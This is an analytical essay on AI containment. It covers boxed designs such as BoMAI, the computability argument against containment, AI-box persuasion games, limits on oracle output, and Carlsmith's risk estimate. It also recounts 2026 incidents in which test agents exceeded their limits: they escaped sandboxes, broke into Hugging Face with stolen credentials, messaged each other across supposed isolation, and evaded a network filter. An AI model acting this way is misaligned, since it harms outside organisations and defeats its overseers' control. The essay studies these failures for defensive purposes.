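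He still favoured simulated worlds for early systems, because they are almost certainly safer than robots. His claim that a superintelligence that wanted to escape would almost certainly do so is a prediction about abilities nobody has observed. The argument that a useful system must have some effect is much stronger, but a system can have an effect without escaping. A company may be willing to let a system influence which molecule a chemist tests next, provided the system has no reason to use that influence for anything else.

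### A box the AI has no reason to leave

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, try to remove that reason. Their design, Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), uses reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to choose actions that bring it a high reward, a number supplied by a person or a program. A very capable ordinary learner could get the most reward by seizing control of whatever supplies it and disabling anyone who might interfere. BoMAI is meant to be equally capable but to gain nothing from such actions.

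BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator replies with text and a reward between 0 and 1. An episode is a fixed number of these exchanges. The room has one door, and no information can leave while it is closed. If the operator presses the button to open the door early, the computer finishes the episode before the door unlocks, with a reward of 0 for each remaining exchange. The next episode starts only when an operator has returned and the door has locked again.

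At step j of episode i, BoMAI chooses its actions to maximise the expected value of

r(i, j) + r(i, j+1) + … + r(i, m−1),

which is the sum of the rewards still to come in that episode. Rewards from later episodes don't appear in the sum.

Suppose an episode has ten exchanges, and after the fourth BoMAI persuades the operator to leave and rob a bank. The last six rewards are then zero. The robbery can't increase the first four, because the computer has already recorded them, and BoMAI's calculation doesn't include any benefit in the next episode. BoMAI would have earned more reward by answering the operator's questions. The same reasoning applies to any other kind of power outside the room, because it would always arrive too late to increase the episode's rewards.

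The design does not restrict which topics BoMAI may address. Cohen and colleagues suggest, for example, that BoMAI could learn to predict the effects of cancer treatments and propose groundbreaking research if the operator supplied enough data. During some episodes a human mentor chooses the actions so that BoMAI can learn from them, and these episodes become rarer as BoMAI has less to learn. The researchers prove that, given certain assumptions, BoMAI eventually earns at least about as much reward as the mentor would, whatever the task.

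The argument so far shows that influence over the outside world would be useless to BoMAI. BoMAI's own model of the world must also represent it as useless, and this is harder to guarantee. When the operator gives a reward, the computer stores it in memory, so the number given and the number stored have always matched. From experience alone, BoMAI can't tell which of them it should maximise. If it settles on the stored number, it might try to trick the operator into starting a process outside that later tampers with the computer.

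Cohen and colleagues deal with this by making BoMAI favour models of the world that use little memory during an episode. Before it has any evidence, BoMAI gives each model a weight proportional to β^ℓ, where ℓ is the number of memory cells the model uses and β is a number between 0 and 1. If β is 1/2, a model that uses ten more cells than an otherwise similar model starts with 1/1,024 of that model's weight.

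An accurate model can treat the outside world as frozen while the door is shut, then use the unlimited memory it has between episodes to compute what happened there. A model in which outside events alter the current rewards has to track those events during the episode. Tracking them should take more memory, so a severe enough penalty on memory use should rule out that model. The researchers prove that as β approaches zero, the probability approaches one that BoMAI will, from some episode onwards, always plan with a model in which affecting the outside world can't increase its current reward.

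The proof depends on several assumptions:

- The true description of the world is among the models BoMAI considers. This requires such an enormous collection of models that nobody could run the algorithm in practice.
- Every sufficiently accurate model that gives BoMAI a reason to influence the outside world uses more memory than the true one. The researchers found that successful game-playing programs tended to use more memory in larger environments, but they say this doesn't settle the matter.
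- Nobody has tampered with the computer.
- The room really does stop information from leaving.

The researchers designed a room to meet the last assumption. The operator sits in a glass box inside two concrete ones, with near-vacuums between the layers and a metal cage around the outside to block radio waves. To type, the operator interrupts laser beams that shine through the glass. If the pressure in either vacuum rises unexpectedly, the computer's memory is erased and explosives destroy the whole structure, with the operator inside. The researchers consider this job much safer than coal mining. They think a nation or a large company could afford the room, but they do not solve the engineering problem of stopping vibrations from carrying information through the supports.

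Even if all the assumptions hold, the theorem shows only that BoMAI eventually becomes safe, not how many episodes that takes. Cohen and colleagues expect BoMAI to learn very early that opening the door ends its rewards, well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans. This is plausible, but they acknowledge that the argument is informal.

The room also wouldn't contain every system equally well. BoMAI has no reason to plan beyond the episode because its designers wrote that limit into the algorithm. Developers can train a language model on short tasks, but they can't directly specify what it will pursue. If it developed a goal that extended beyond the episode, it would have a reason to influence the operator before the door opened. The safety result therefore depends both on the room limiting what the system can affect and on the system having no goals beyond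 the episode.

A drug company also couldn't reward BoMAI for a molecule that later succeeded in the laboratory, because the episode would already be over. The operator would have to judge each proposal before leaving the room, so BoMAI would learn to make proposals that convinced the operator, whether or not they were correct. Cohen and colleagues suggest asking BoMAI in a later episode for the best argument against its proposal. They think people could fix bad answers by trial and error, provided that BoMAI wasn't trying to gain power. Its answers could still affect the outside world once the operator left, even if BoMAI had no incentive to cause those effects.

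### Whether anyone can compute containment

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argue that total containment is impossible because no program can reliably predict whether any given program will harm people.

The proof uses the *halting problem*, the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no program can check this correctly for every program and input. If such a checker existed, someone could write a program that ran the checker on itself and then did the opposite of what it predicted, so the checker would be wrong about that program.

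Suppose a program called Harm could always correctly report whether running any given program on any given input will harm people. For any program T and input I, we could write a new program that runs T on I and then, if T finishes, does something harmful. Running T harms nobody by itself, so the new program is harmful if and only if T halts. We could therefore use Harm to find out whether T halts. Turing showed that no program can do this for every T and I, so Harm can't exist.

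Alfonseca and colleagues apply this result to containment by assuming that a superintelligence could run any program and that at least one of its available operations harms people. They call a machine containable if a control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. A strategy that always did this correctly would need something like Harm, so no single strategy can work in every case.

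The proof is valid, but it covers less than the title suggests. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, points out that the theorem concerns a procedure for judging any program, whereas a developer needs to judge a particular one. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is easy to predict. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement.

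CSER adds that developers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs, even if it surpasses people at every task they routinely face. Developers can also write code that is easier to check. For instance, they might start with components they have proved safe and combine them only in ways that keep the whole program provably safe. They could produce an unlimited number of safe programs this way without needing a test that works on all programs.

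Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this reply. They argue that mathematical verification works only for very restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, and that a machine meant to deal with epidemics or poverty would need the state of the whole world as input. This is a serious practical objection, and CSER agrees that complex programs may have unforeseen consequences. But the difficulty of checking a large program does not follow from the theorem, and it would remain even if the halting problem were solvable.

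A checker can also avoid dangerous mistakes by approving only the programs it can prove harmless and blocking all others, including many harmless ones. The theorem rules out a checker that blocks every harmful program and approves every harmless one, but not a checker whose only mistakes are blocking harmless programs. The drug company could accept those mistakes if enough good molecules still got through. But a superintelligence might be so hard to understand that a cautious checker would approve almost nothing, and the company would get almost no drugs from the system.

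Isolation works without predicting harm. A locked room with no connections stops any program inside it, harmful or harmless, from acting outside. This would protect people, but it doesn't meet Alfonseca and colleagues' definition of containment, which requires the strategy to allow harmless actions. Their proof relies on isolation when they say that running the program T can't hurt anyone because T has no contact with the outside world. They also consider shutting a superintelligence in a shielded cage, but object that people would lose the benefits of having built it.

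The theorem and Chalmers's argument therefore support similar conclusions. People can't have a gatekeeper that allows every benefit and prevents every harm, but they can give up some benefits for more safety. Alfonseca and colleagues say that the best practical outcome would be a very small chance of error. They note that nobody has proved that opening an app on a phone won't start a nuclear war, and people use phones anyway. They doubt that the same confidence would be reasonable with a superintelligence. That doubt is fair, but it concerns evidence rather than computability.

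### Boundaries that gave way in 2026

The systems that developers were testing in 2026 all ran on ordinary computers behind software barriers, rather than in a room like BoMAI's. In several cases they affected real organisations that had nothing to do with the tests.

| Date in 2026 | Assigned task | Assumed boundary | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI test of skill at breaking into computers | Sandbox with very limited network access | Agents reached the internet through an unknown flaw and broke into Hugging Face |
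| July (disclosed) | Anthropic cybersecurity tests | Test environments cut off from the internet | The environments had internet access, and models breached three organisations |
| August | AISI test runs | Limits on which actions had approval | 19 unsanctioned actions across 122 runs |
| September | Work in an OpenAI training run | Filter on network connections | An agent got past the filter and queried an outside chatbot |

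The Hugging Face case is the clearest example of an existing boundary that failed. OpenAI was running GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model in a *sandbox*, an environment meant to isolate whatever runs inside it. According to *What went wrong* (Gold, 2026), the sandbox allowed very limited network access so that the agents could install software they needed. The software that provided this access had a flaw that neither OpenAI nor the software's maker knew about. The agents exploited it to reach the open internet, then used stolen credentials and other weaknesses to enter Hugging Face's systems.

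Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Early accounts, such as Express Computer's *When the sandbox breaks*, reported that they were looking for the answers to the test and had correctly worked out where to find them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, later concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked. Either way, they left their environment to get something connected with the task, as in Babcock and colleagues' story about Mario.

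METR also found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had supposedly isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. The kind of container Babcock and colleagues described should have prevented both this communication and the escape.

The attack took place from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI's technical report says the company traced it to its own agents on 20 July. An off-switch could have ended the attack, but OpenAI evidently didn't know at the time that it needed to use one. Express Computer reports that the unreleased model had already escaped from internal sandboxes in earlier tests, though without attacking anyone outside. OpenAI therefore had some warning that its barriers might not hold.

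At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had breached three real organisations in tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. ITPro's *The OpenAI and Anthropic containment breaches are a bit spooky* attributes the breaches to a miscommunication with a testing partner that accidentally gave the models internet access. The models did not have to defeat a barrier to get online, because the barrier Anthropic thought it had was missing. The incidents show what the models did once they had access, but they provide little evidence about whether the models could have escaped from a properly isolated environment.

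A company can often find a misconfigured boundary by trying to reach the internet from inside the test environment before it puts the model there. That check would not reveal an unknown flaw in the sandbox. Protecting against such flaws requires fewer connections, more barriers, or someone watching who can intervene in time.

According to ITPro, the main lesson for businesses is to set the limits correctly and keep checking them. It regards the agents as software that did what its developers directed, and suggests that an agent reported to have left escape instructions for later versions of itself may have been updating a file of notes as part of its task. This is a useful warning against treating every incident as an attempt to escape. But a barrier has to hold whatever the explanation. The break-in at Hugging Face was just as harmful even though the software was following a goal someone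 had given it.

Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026*, reports that agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of AISI's 122 runs, or about 8%. These runs are harder to classify because an action can be unauthorised even if no barrier blocks it. A limit that exists only as an instruction works only if the system follows it. AISI's test conditions were permissive, so the 8% figure is not an estimate of how often agents do this in everyday use.

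According to the Press Trust of India, the agent in the September incident got past a filter that should have limited its connections, and OpenAI stopped that training run. The company then paused other work in which its most capable models used tools. The Associated Press linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer, including the Medicare portal in June.

By the end of November, writers were grouping these incidents under a single headline about escaping AI. Miner (2026) objects to this in *“The AI Escaped” Is Four Different Stories*. He distinguishes between the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic's misconfigured tests, and a case involving the security firm Pillar Security and the programming tool Cursor, in which the problem was misplaced trust in the host computer. His fourth example, Anthropic's Siren, was a controlled study with decoys. Miner traces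 the three real failures to weaknesses in ordinary computer infrastructure, the kind that school districts' technology offices already manage.

After the Hugging Face attack, several security specialists called for stricter isolation. In IT Brew's *OpenAI's cutting-edge models broke free of their sandbox—and caused chaos*, Rafe Pilling of the security company Sophos said that OpenAI should have run the test on machines with no internet connection. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University told CNN that companies might have to fly engineers to a data centre to plug in directly, and should be able to cut off a model's network access by hand. These measures would probably have prevented the attack, but they are inconvenient, which may be why OpenAI hadn't adopted them for a hacking test.

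The incidents show that causal control often fails when people implement it badly, and sometimes when they implement it with reasonable care, but they don't show that it can't work. Every boundary in the table consisted of software, settings or instructions. Nobody has reported an AI agent escaping from a machine with no outside connections, but very few people want to use such a machine, so the lack of reports is weak evidence that full isolation works. As agents get better at finding flaws, companies may have to give up more convenience to get the same protection.

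### Whether a topic restriction would have applied

The Hugging Face agents were working on their assigned subject. IT Brew quotes OpenAI as saying that the evaluation prompted models to pursue "advanced exploitation using complex attack paths". A rule confining the agents to computer security would have allowed the attack as well as the test. Forbidding the subject would have prevented the attack, but the test could not have been run either. The attack was wrong because of whose computers the agents entered, and a restriction on subjects doesn't specify which computers they may enter.

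An output restriction might still have helped. OpenAI believes its public safeguards would have done so, which is plausible because its cyber classifiers are designed to detect the kind of material involved in breaking into a company. But the filter would have worked because it happened to cover the method the agents used, and OpenAI had switched it off for a test that needed the same method.

Anthropic's models were also doing cybersecurity tests, so a topic restriction wouldn't have kept them away from the three organisations. In the September case, the agent sent a query to another chatbot. A query on any topic, including the agent's assigned work, would have crossed the boundary.

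The drug company's rule would have similar gaps. Suppose its model needs the results of a rival's trial to choose between two molecules, and breaks into the rival's server to get them. The model is still working on cancer drugs, and every file it takes is about them. A separate ban on hacking might catch this, if a filter checked the model's actions as well as its answers to chemists. But the company could prevent it more directly by giving the model no connection to the rival's server, without having to decide what subject the theft falls under.

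During the Hugging Face incident, a topic restriction hindered the defenders. Express Computer reports that when Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with a leading American model, its safeguards blocked the malicious material they needed to examine. The staff turned to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, partly because they could run it on their own systems and keep the attackers' data and the stolen credentials there.

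## Answers as a way of acting on the world

Even an isolated model can affect the world if someone reads its answers. When a chemist makes a molecule that the cancer-drug company's model named, and a patient takes it, the model's answer is one of the causes of what happens to the patient, much as a doctor's prescription is.

Topic restriction and causal control therefore overlap. If the company forbids its model to discuss the chemists' private lives, it also removes one way the model could influence them. How much that protects anyone depends on what a system could achieve through text alone.

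### What a powerful mind might do with a channel

Yudkowsky takes an extreme position in the second point of *AGI Ruin*, claiming that a mind with "sufficiently high cognitive powers" and any "medium-bandwidth" channel to the world could easily gain overwhelming abilities and stop needing human infrastructure. In his example, a system gets onto the internet and emails DNA sequences to firms that make proteins to order. It bribes or persuades someone who doesn't know an AI is involved to mix the proteins in a beaker. The proteins form a tiny factory that builds self-copying machines, which spread through the atmosphere, enter people's bodies and kill everyone at once.

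The example depends on several premises:

- The channel can carry a design.
- Someone at the other end will do the physical work.
- Physics allows such machines, and ordinary laboratory ingredients are enough to start making them.
- The system can work out the design with few failed attempts.
- Nobody notices and stops it in time.

The first premise is easy to grant. Yudkowsky doesn't say how much information "medium" means, but a protein of 300 amino acids, each one of 20 kinds, takes only about 1,300 bits to specify. An email could hold hundreds of such designs. For the third premise, he relies on detailed analyses of the minimum that nanotechnology could do. Living cells also show that microscopic machines can copy themselves, although no known cell does everything in his story.

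The fourth premise depends on what counts as "sufficiently" powerful. Yudkowsky recalls critics who doubted that even a superintelligence could predict how proteins fold without planet-sized computers. Few people have said this since AlphaFold 2. He also argues that a mind much smarter than ours could learn from less evidence than we need, and AlphaZero's rapid progress at Go suggests that human ability is not an upper limit.

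These are good reasons to distrust confident claims about what machines will never do, but they are weak evidence that a system could design a working nanofactory without experiments. AlphaFold learned from protein structures that people had spent decades measuring. AlphaZero was given the exact rules of its games and could play as many as it needed, but nobody can simulate chemistry that exactly. A system that needed experiments would have to send many requests and wait for the results, and each request could make someone suspicious.

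The wording also makes the claim difficult to test. If a system failed to take over through a text channel, a defender could reply that it wasn't powerful enough. Yudkowsky presents nanotechnology as a lower bound, so a flaw in this plan wouldn't rule out a better one that nobody has thought of. But this makes the argument depend on abilities that people can't describe or measure, and it is little help in judging whether any particular system has them.

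An isolated model couldn't send the emails in the example. But later in the essay, Yudkowsky says that a system with much greater general intelligence than humans could probably be dangerous just by producing outputs people look at. If he is right, such a system could do harm through the answers on the chemist's screen. Like Chalmers, he worries more if the system has read a great deal of human writing.

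### Talking a gatekeeper round

The second premise, that someone will do what the system wants, is the easiest to study. In 2002, people were telling Yudkowsky that they could keep a dangerous AI on sealed hardware and refuse to release it. He offered to play the AI in a private text chat. The other player, the *gatekeeper*, could resolve beforehand never to give in. They would talk for at least two hours, and if the gatekeeper hadn't released him by then, Yudkowsky would pay $10. He played Nathan Russell in March and David McFadzean, for $20, in July. Both released him.

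Yudkowsky then wrote rules for later games. The AI player may not offer real money or make real threats, and has to persuade the gatekeeper to release the AI voluntarily. The gatekeeper has to keep talking but may resist in any way, even by refusing without a reason. Neither player may reveal the conversation unless both agree.

In *Shut up and do the impossible!*, Yudkowsky describes three more games against people who offered stakes of thousands of dollars. He won one, lost the next two and stopped playing, with a record of three wins in five. Even if these games were a random sample, a 95% confidence interval for his success rate would run from about 15% to 95%. He has kept the transcripts secret, partly so that nobody can read them and say they would have acted differently. He says he used no special trick, and calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

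Other people have tried the AI box experiment. According to LessWrong's *AI Boxing (Containment)*, Justin Corwin played 26 games with no time limit against people he had approached himself, and he also got out in many but not all of them. Tuxedage's *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* describes one game played as the gatekeeper and one as the AI, then proposes changes to the rules. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes a gatekeeper's defeat. In *I played as AI in AI Box and it was generally frustrating*, the AI player lost to a gatekeeper who found the game uninteresting. Nobody knows how many failures went unreported, so a success rate can't be calculated from these accounts.

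One winner did publish a log. In *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)*, pinkgothic (2015) played the AI and expected to lose. Beforehand, the gatekeeper put the chance that he would let pinkgothic out at 0%. He gave a real question-answering AI a 25% chance of persuading him and an 80% chance of persuading an average person. He let pinkgothic out within the agreed two and a half hours. Part of the log is missing, and the players reconstructed that part from memory. One reader replied that they would never have done what the gatekeeper did, but that someone would, as soon as the AI seemed sentient and not obviously evil. Another reader still didn't believe the result.

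The sceptics have a reasonable case. As *What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment* points out, prison guards rarely release prisoners voluntarily, even prisoners cleverer than they are. A gatekeeper in a game risks only a few dollars and some embarrassment, and may enjoy a good story. A real gatekeeper could ask for a night to think and consult colleagues, which the game's rules forbid. In other ways the game is harder for the AI than real life would be, because the AI player has only human intelligence and a few hours, while the drug company's model might talk to dozens of chemists for years.

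The rules also exclude escape through the AI's answers, the route that matters most to a drug company. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can provide one, and both must assume that it works. If the gatekeeper accepts blueprints for a nanofactory that the AI could obviously use to escape, the AI still hasn't won. The game tests only whether someone will open the box, not whether it is safe to use what the AI produces, as the company would every day.

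At least one person has changed his mind about a system after talking to it. In 2022 Google asked an engineer, Blake Lemoine, to find out whether its language model LaMDA used discriminatory language. During their conversations he became convinced that it was sentient, and he went public, as *Artificial Influence* (2023) recounts. Nobody had designed LaMDA to persuade him of this. His assignment was narrow, but the conversations evidently went beyond it.

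### AI systems against expert persuaders

Better evidence about persuasion now exists, although it concerns opinions and donations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers assigned partners at random and didn't tell participants which kind they had. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. For comparison, other participants chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

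| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion compared with neutral chat (points) | AI's additional shift (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The human debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them later returned for coaching with a tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. They still trailed the AI by 4.1 points.

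In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, competed against 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for that charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. Under those limits, it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could barely tell which partners had made things up.

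When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after four and a half months. The participants were also paid volunteers talking to strangers about subjects where changing their minds had few consequences for them. Nobody asked them to break a rule they had promised to keep, and a trained gatekeeper might respond very differently.

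These experiments support a modest version of Yudkowsky's second premise. Current systems can already influence people through text more effectively than skilled humans can, at least when instructed to. But moving an opinion by 13 points for an afternoon is very far from controlling someone's mind. The result with the slower AI may be the most useful one for the company, because it suggests that narrowing the answer channel reduces the influence of the answers.

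### Counting the bits

A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information. A page of prose has about 500 words, or 3,000 characters including spaces. English is quite predictable, so we can reasonably assume that each character carries about 1 bit. The page then carries about 3,000 bits, as much as 3,000 yes-or-no answers can. If the system could use 26 letters and a space in any order, each character could carry up to log₂ 27, or about 4.75 bits, and the page could carry over 14,000 bits. Such a page would look like gibberish to a chemist, but a program elsewhere might be able to decode it.

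Under the first assumption, and at six characters per word, the AI's average reply in the persuasion experiments contained nearly 1,800 bits, and six replies contained over 10,000. A person asking one yes-or-no question a minute would need more than a week without sleep to get as much information as those six replies contained.

*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a companion to Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom's 2012 paper, recommends narrowing an oracle's output for this reason. If the oracle can reply only "yes", "no" or "undetermined", it should take much longer to manipulate people. Each answer then carries up to log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, whereas a probability with a thousand possible values can carry about 10 bits. The operators also have to control when the answer appears, because an oracle that could choose among 1,024 distinguishable moments could convey another 10 bits.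 They can prevent this by releasing every answer at a fixed time.

Restricting an answer to a few bits doesn't limit the harm it can do. The question "Is this drug safe to give to everyone?" needs only a one-bit answer, and a false "yes" could kill many people. The bit count limits how many different messages the system can send, but the effect of each message depends on what people have arranged to do when they receive it. A series of short answers about which research to fund could steer science toward the system's objectives without any single answer looking suspicious.

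Limiting answers to fewer bits therefore helps most against the kind of manipulation seen in the AI-box games, which needs room for argument, flattery and pleading. It helps much less when people already intend to do whatever the answer recommends.

### Choosing questions by their consequences

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom advised people to ask an oracle AI narrow questions whose answers they could check and whose consequences they could reverse. People could ask for a better bulldozer but should not ask for a new world economy. Engineers can test a bulldozer in an empty field and switch it off if it malfunctions, but no one can test a new world economy in isolation. By the time anyone knew whether it worked, people would have given up their old jobs and institutions, and might depend on the oracle to keep the new ones running.

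Limiting questions to subjects such as bulldozers is a topic restriction, but its purpose is to limit the effects of the AI's answers. Bulldozers are a good subject because people can limit what happens after a bad answer. Most of that safety would be gone if someone asked for a bulldozer that could build other bulldozers without supervision, even though the subject would be the same.

Operators can also check an oracle's answers by sampling them. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* suggests asking only questions that people could answer themselves given enough time, then testing perhaps a thousand of the answers in full. The operators have to choose these at random after the oracle has replied, because an oracle that could guess which answers they would test might lie only in the others.

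Suppose a fraction p of an oracle's answers is bad and a full test always detects a bad one. The chance that testing 1,000 randomly chosen answers finds nothing is then (1 − p)^1000. If 1% of the answers are bad, this chance is about 1 in 23,000. If one answer in a thousand is bad, the operators would miss the problem 37% of the time, and if one in a million is a disastrous lie, they would miss it 99.9% of the time. Sampling gives a good estimate of ordinary reliability but little protection against a system that lies only when the answer matters most. The operators would have to check that answer itself, however long it took.

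Another option is to put the same question to several different oracles that can't communicate. A lie would then succeed only if they all told the same one. But their isolation shouldn't be taken for granted, since OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents exchanged tens of thousands of messages in July 2026.

Topic restrictions can also protect the gatekeepers. The company could require dry answers and forbid the model to discuss its confinement, the chemists' families or anything else it might use to influence the chemists. The company could also train its staff to recognise manipulation, screen out those most susceptible to it and rotate the rest so that nobody spends months with the model. It could give the people who talk to the model no power to release it.

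The ban on sensitive subjects removes a means of persuasion. It would have prevented much of what an AI player might try, and perhaps the conversations that convinced Lemoine. Its usual weakness is that something must recognise a forbidden subject, which is difficult in free text because a remark about a patient's daughter may be part of the chemistry, a kindness or an attempt to manipulate the reader. Restricting answers to a fixed form, with spaces for a molecule and three measurements, leaves much less to check. Separating the people who talk to the model from the people who can release it is stronger still, because it doesn't depend on what the model says, though a persuaded chemist could carry a message to someone with more authority.

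### Proofs that nobody has to read

Yudkowsky has described an oracle that takes these precautions about as far as they can go, the *Zermelo–Fraenkel provability oracle*. It is named after a standard set of axioms from which mathematicians can derive nearly all of ordinary mathematics. People choose a statement, and the oracle tries to prove it from the axioms. A simple program then checks every step and outputs 1 if the proof is valid and 0 if it isn't. Afterward, thermite, a mixture that burns hot enough to melt steel, destroys the proof and the rest of the apparatus, so nobody ever reads what the oracle wrote.

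If the checker works correctly, a 1 means that a proof exists, even if the oracle is deceptive. A 0 may mean that the statement is unprovable, or that the oracle failed to find a proof or withheld one. The oracle can therefore hide a valid proof, but it can't pass off an invalid one, and it can't use a single bit to argue for its freedom.

Yudkowsky thinks this might be safe but useless for protecting the world from other dangerous AIs. He argues that researchers on that problem spend most of their time working out which theorems to prove, and seldom need to know whether a particular statement follows from the axioms. They could ask the oracle to suggest theorems or outline a safe AI, but then it would have a rich channel again, and it might hide a flaw in a design that people would go on to build.

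His objection concerns a very demanding purpose. An oracle that settled famous conjectures would be enormously valuable to mathematicians even if it saved nobody. The arrangement is safe because the checker works even if the oracle is untrustworthy, and because only a single bit leaves the room. Restricting the subject to mathematics would not be enough, since an oracle that wrote essays about mathematics could still flatter its readers or teach them to build something dangerous.

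The drug company couldn't copy this arrangement for its main work. No set of mathematical axioms implies that a molecule will cure a patient, because that depends on facts about human bodies. The model might prove that a molecule fits a protein in a simulation, but somebody would still have to check whether the simulation was accurate.

### A molecule that people will make

Suppose the company accepts only a ranked list of ten molecules from a catalogue of a million, with no explanation. Each choice carries at most about 20 bits, so the list carries at most about 200, roughly as much information as 33 words of prose. A single freely designed molecule would carry about the same, given the common rough estimate that there are 10^60 possible molecules the size of a typical drug. Neither kind of answer gives the AI much room for persuasion.

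But the company intends to make the molecule and put it into people. In Yudkowsky's story the AI has to bribe or deceive someone into mixing its ingredients, whereas here the chemists do it as part of their job. *Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible* (2018) raises a similar problem with an AI that arrives in a message from aliens. People run it on an isolated computer on the Moon, with bombs ready to destroy it, and it offers them blueprints for tiny robots to cure cancer. They have to decide whether to build something they don't understand, and the bombs don't help them decide.

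The company is in a better position because it can test a molecule without trusting the model's claims about it. Chemists can measure whether the molecule binds to the tumour's protein and whether it kills healthy cells, and doctors can then give it to a few volunteers. These tests are good at catching mistakes but less reliable against a system whose goal is to cause harm, because it could search for a molecule that passes every standard test and damages the heart ten years later. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* calls such hidden dangers "poison pills". To find one, the model would have to predict effects that the tests miss, which may be far harder than finding an ordinary drug. It would be harder still if the company kept the details of its tests from the model.

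Since testing can't exclude this completely, the company also has to limit the damage from a molecule that passes by mistake. An ordinary drug can't copy itself, and it harms only the people who take it. If the company starts with a small trial, expands slowly and keeps watching patients for years, it can stop production when something goes wrong. A slow poison could still injure many people before anyone noticed.

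The description "cancer drugs" is too loose to guarantee this. Some cancer treatments use viruses that infect and destroy tumour cells, and a virus can copy itself. A model that designed one would be working on the permitted subject, yet a hidden flaw in the virus might spread from patient to patient. The same is true of the aliens' robots. The company would do better to define the permitted output as a small, stable molecule, chosen from an existing catalogue and made by its own staff using standard methods. It could then let the model think about any subject that helped it choose.

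Restricting a system's topics can therefore limit its effects if the restriction confines it to answers that people can verify without trusting it, and if people also limit what they do with those answers. The provability oracle meets the first condition almost perfectly, but a catalogue molecule meets it only in part, so the company has to rely more on small trials and the ability to stop. If a manager asked the same model how to reorganise the company, no laboratory could check the advice, and the people who knew the old system might have left by the time the advice proved to be bad.

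## Which restriction matters in arguments about existential risk

A harmful molecule could injure thousands of people without ending humanity's prospects. To judge which restrictions might prevent an existential catastrophe, we need an account of how one could happen. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, divides his account into six premises and gives a probability for each, so we can look for points where containment would prevent the catastrophe.

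The argument is about what Carlsmith calls APS (advanced, planning and strategically aware) systems. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, and they model the world well enough to represent what they could gain from power over people. An APS system doesn't have to be good at everything. The drug company's model would qualify if it were the best researcher in the world, planned its own work, and could predict that controlling more laboratories would help it.

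Such a system might seek power without valuing it for its own sake, because money, computers and freedom from interference help with almost any objective. This idea is called *instrumental convergence*. In a simple example, OpenAI trained teams of AIs to play hide and seek in a simulation and rewarded them only for hiding or finding, but they also learned to take control of the movable blocks and ramps. By contrast, a program that runs an electricity grid and wrongly favours one town during storms has a harmful fault, but it isn't seeking power.

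The premises concern the period up to 2070, and each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems (65%).
2. People have strong incentives to build and deploy them (80%).
3. It is much harder to build APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will but still look attractive to deploy (40%).
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
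5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe (95%).

Multiplying these probabilities gives about 5%. Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10% in May 2022, but he is not very confident in the exact numbers. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

No restriction on a particular system affects whether APS systems become possible, or whether it would be a catastrophe for people to lose all power. Collections of specialised systems could weaken the incentive to build APS systems if they did most of the work people wanted. Causal control could help at more steps of the argument. Designers would have an easier job if a system had to behave well only in surroundings they controlled. A barrier could stop an attempt to gain power before the damage reached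 a trillion dollars, and a working off-switch could stop the attempt before people lost the ability to use the switch.

If containment halved the chance that power-seeking grows into permanent disempowerment, from 40% to 20%, the total risk would also halve, to about 2.6%. But the same barrier shouldn't be counted several times. The 40% applies only after AI systems have done a trillion dollars of damage, and by then the barriers would usually have failed.

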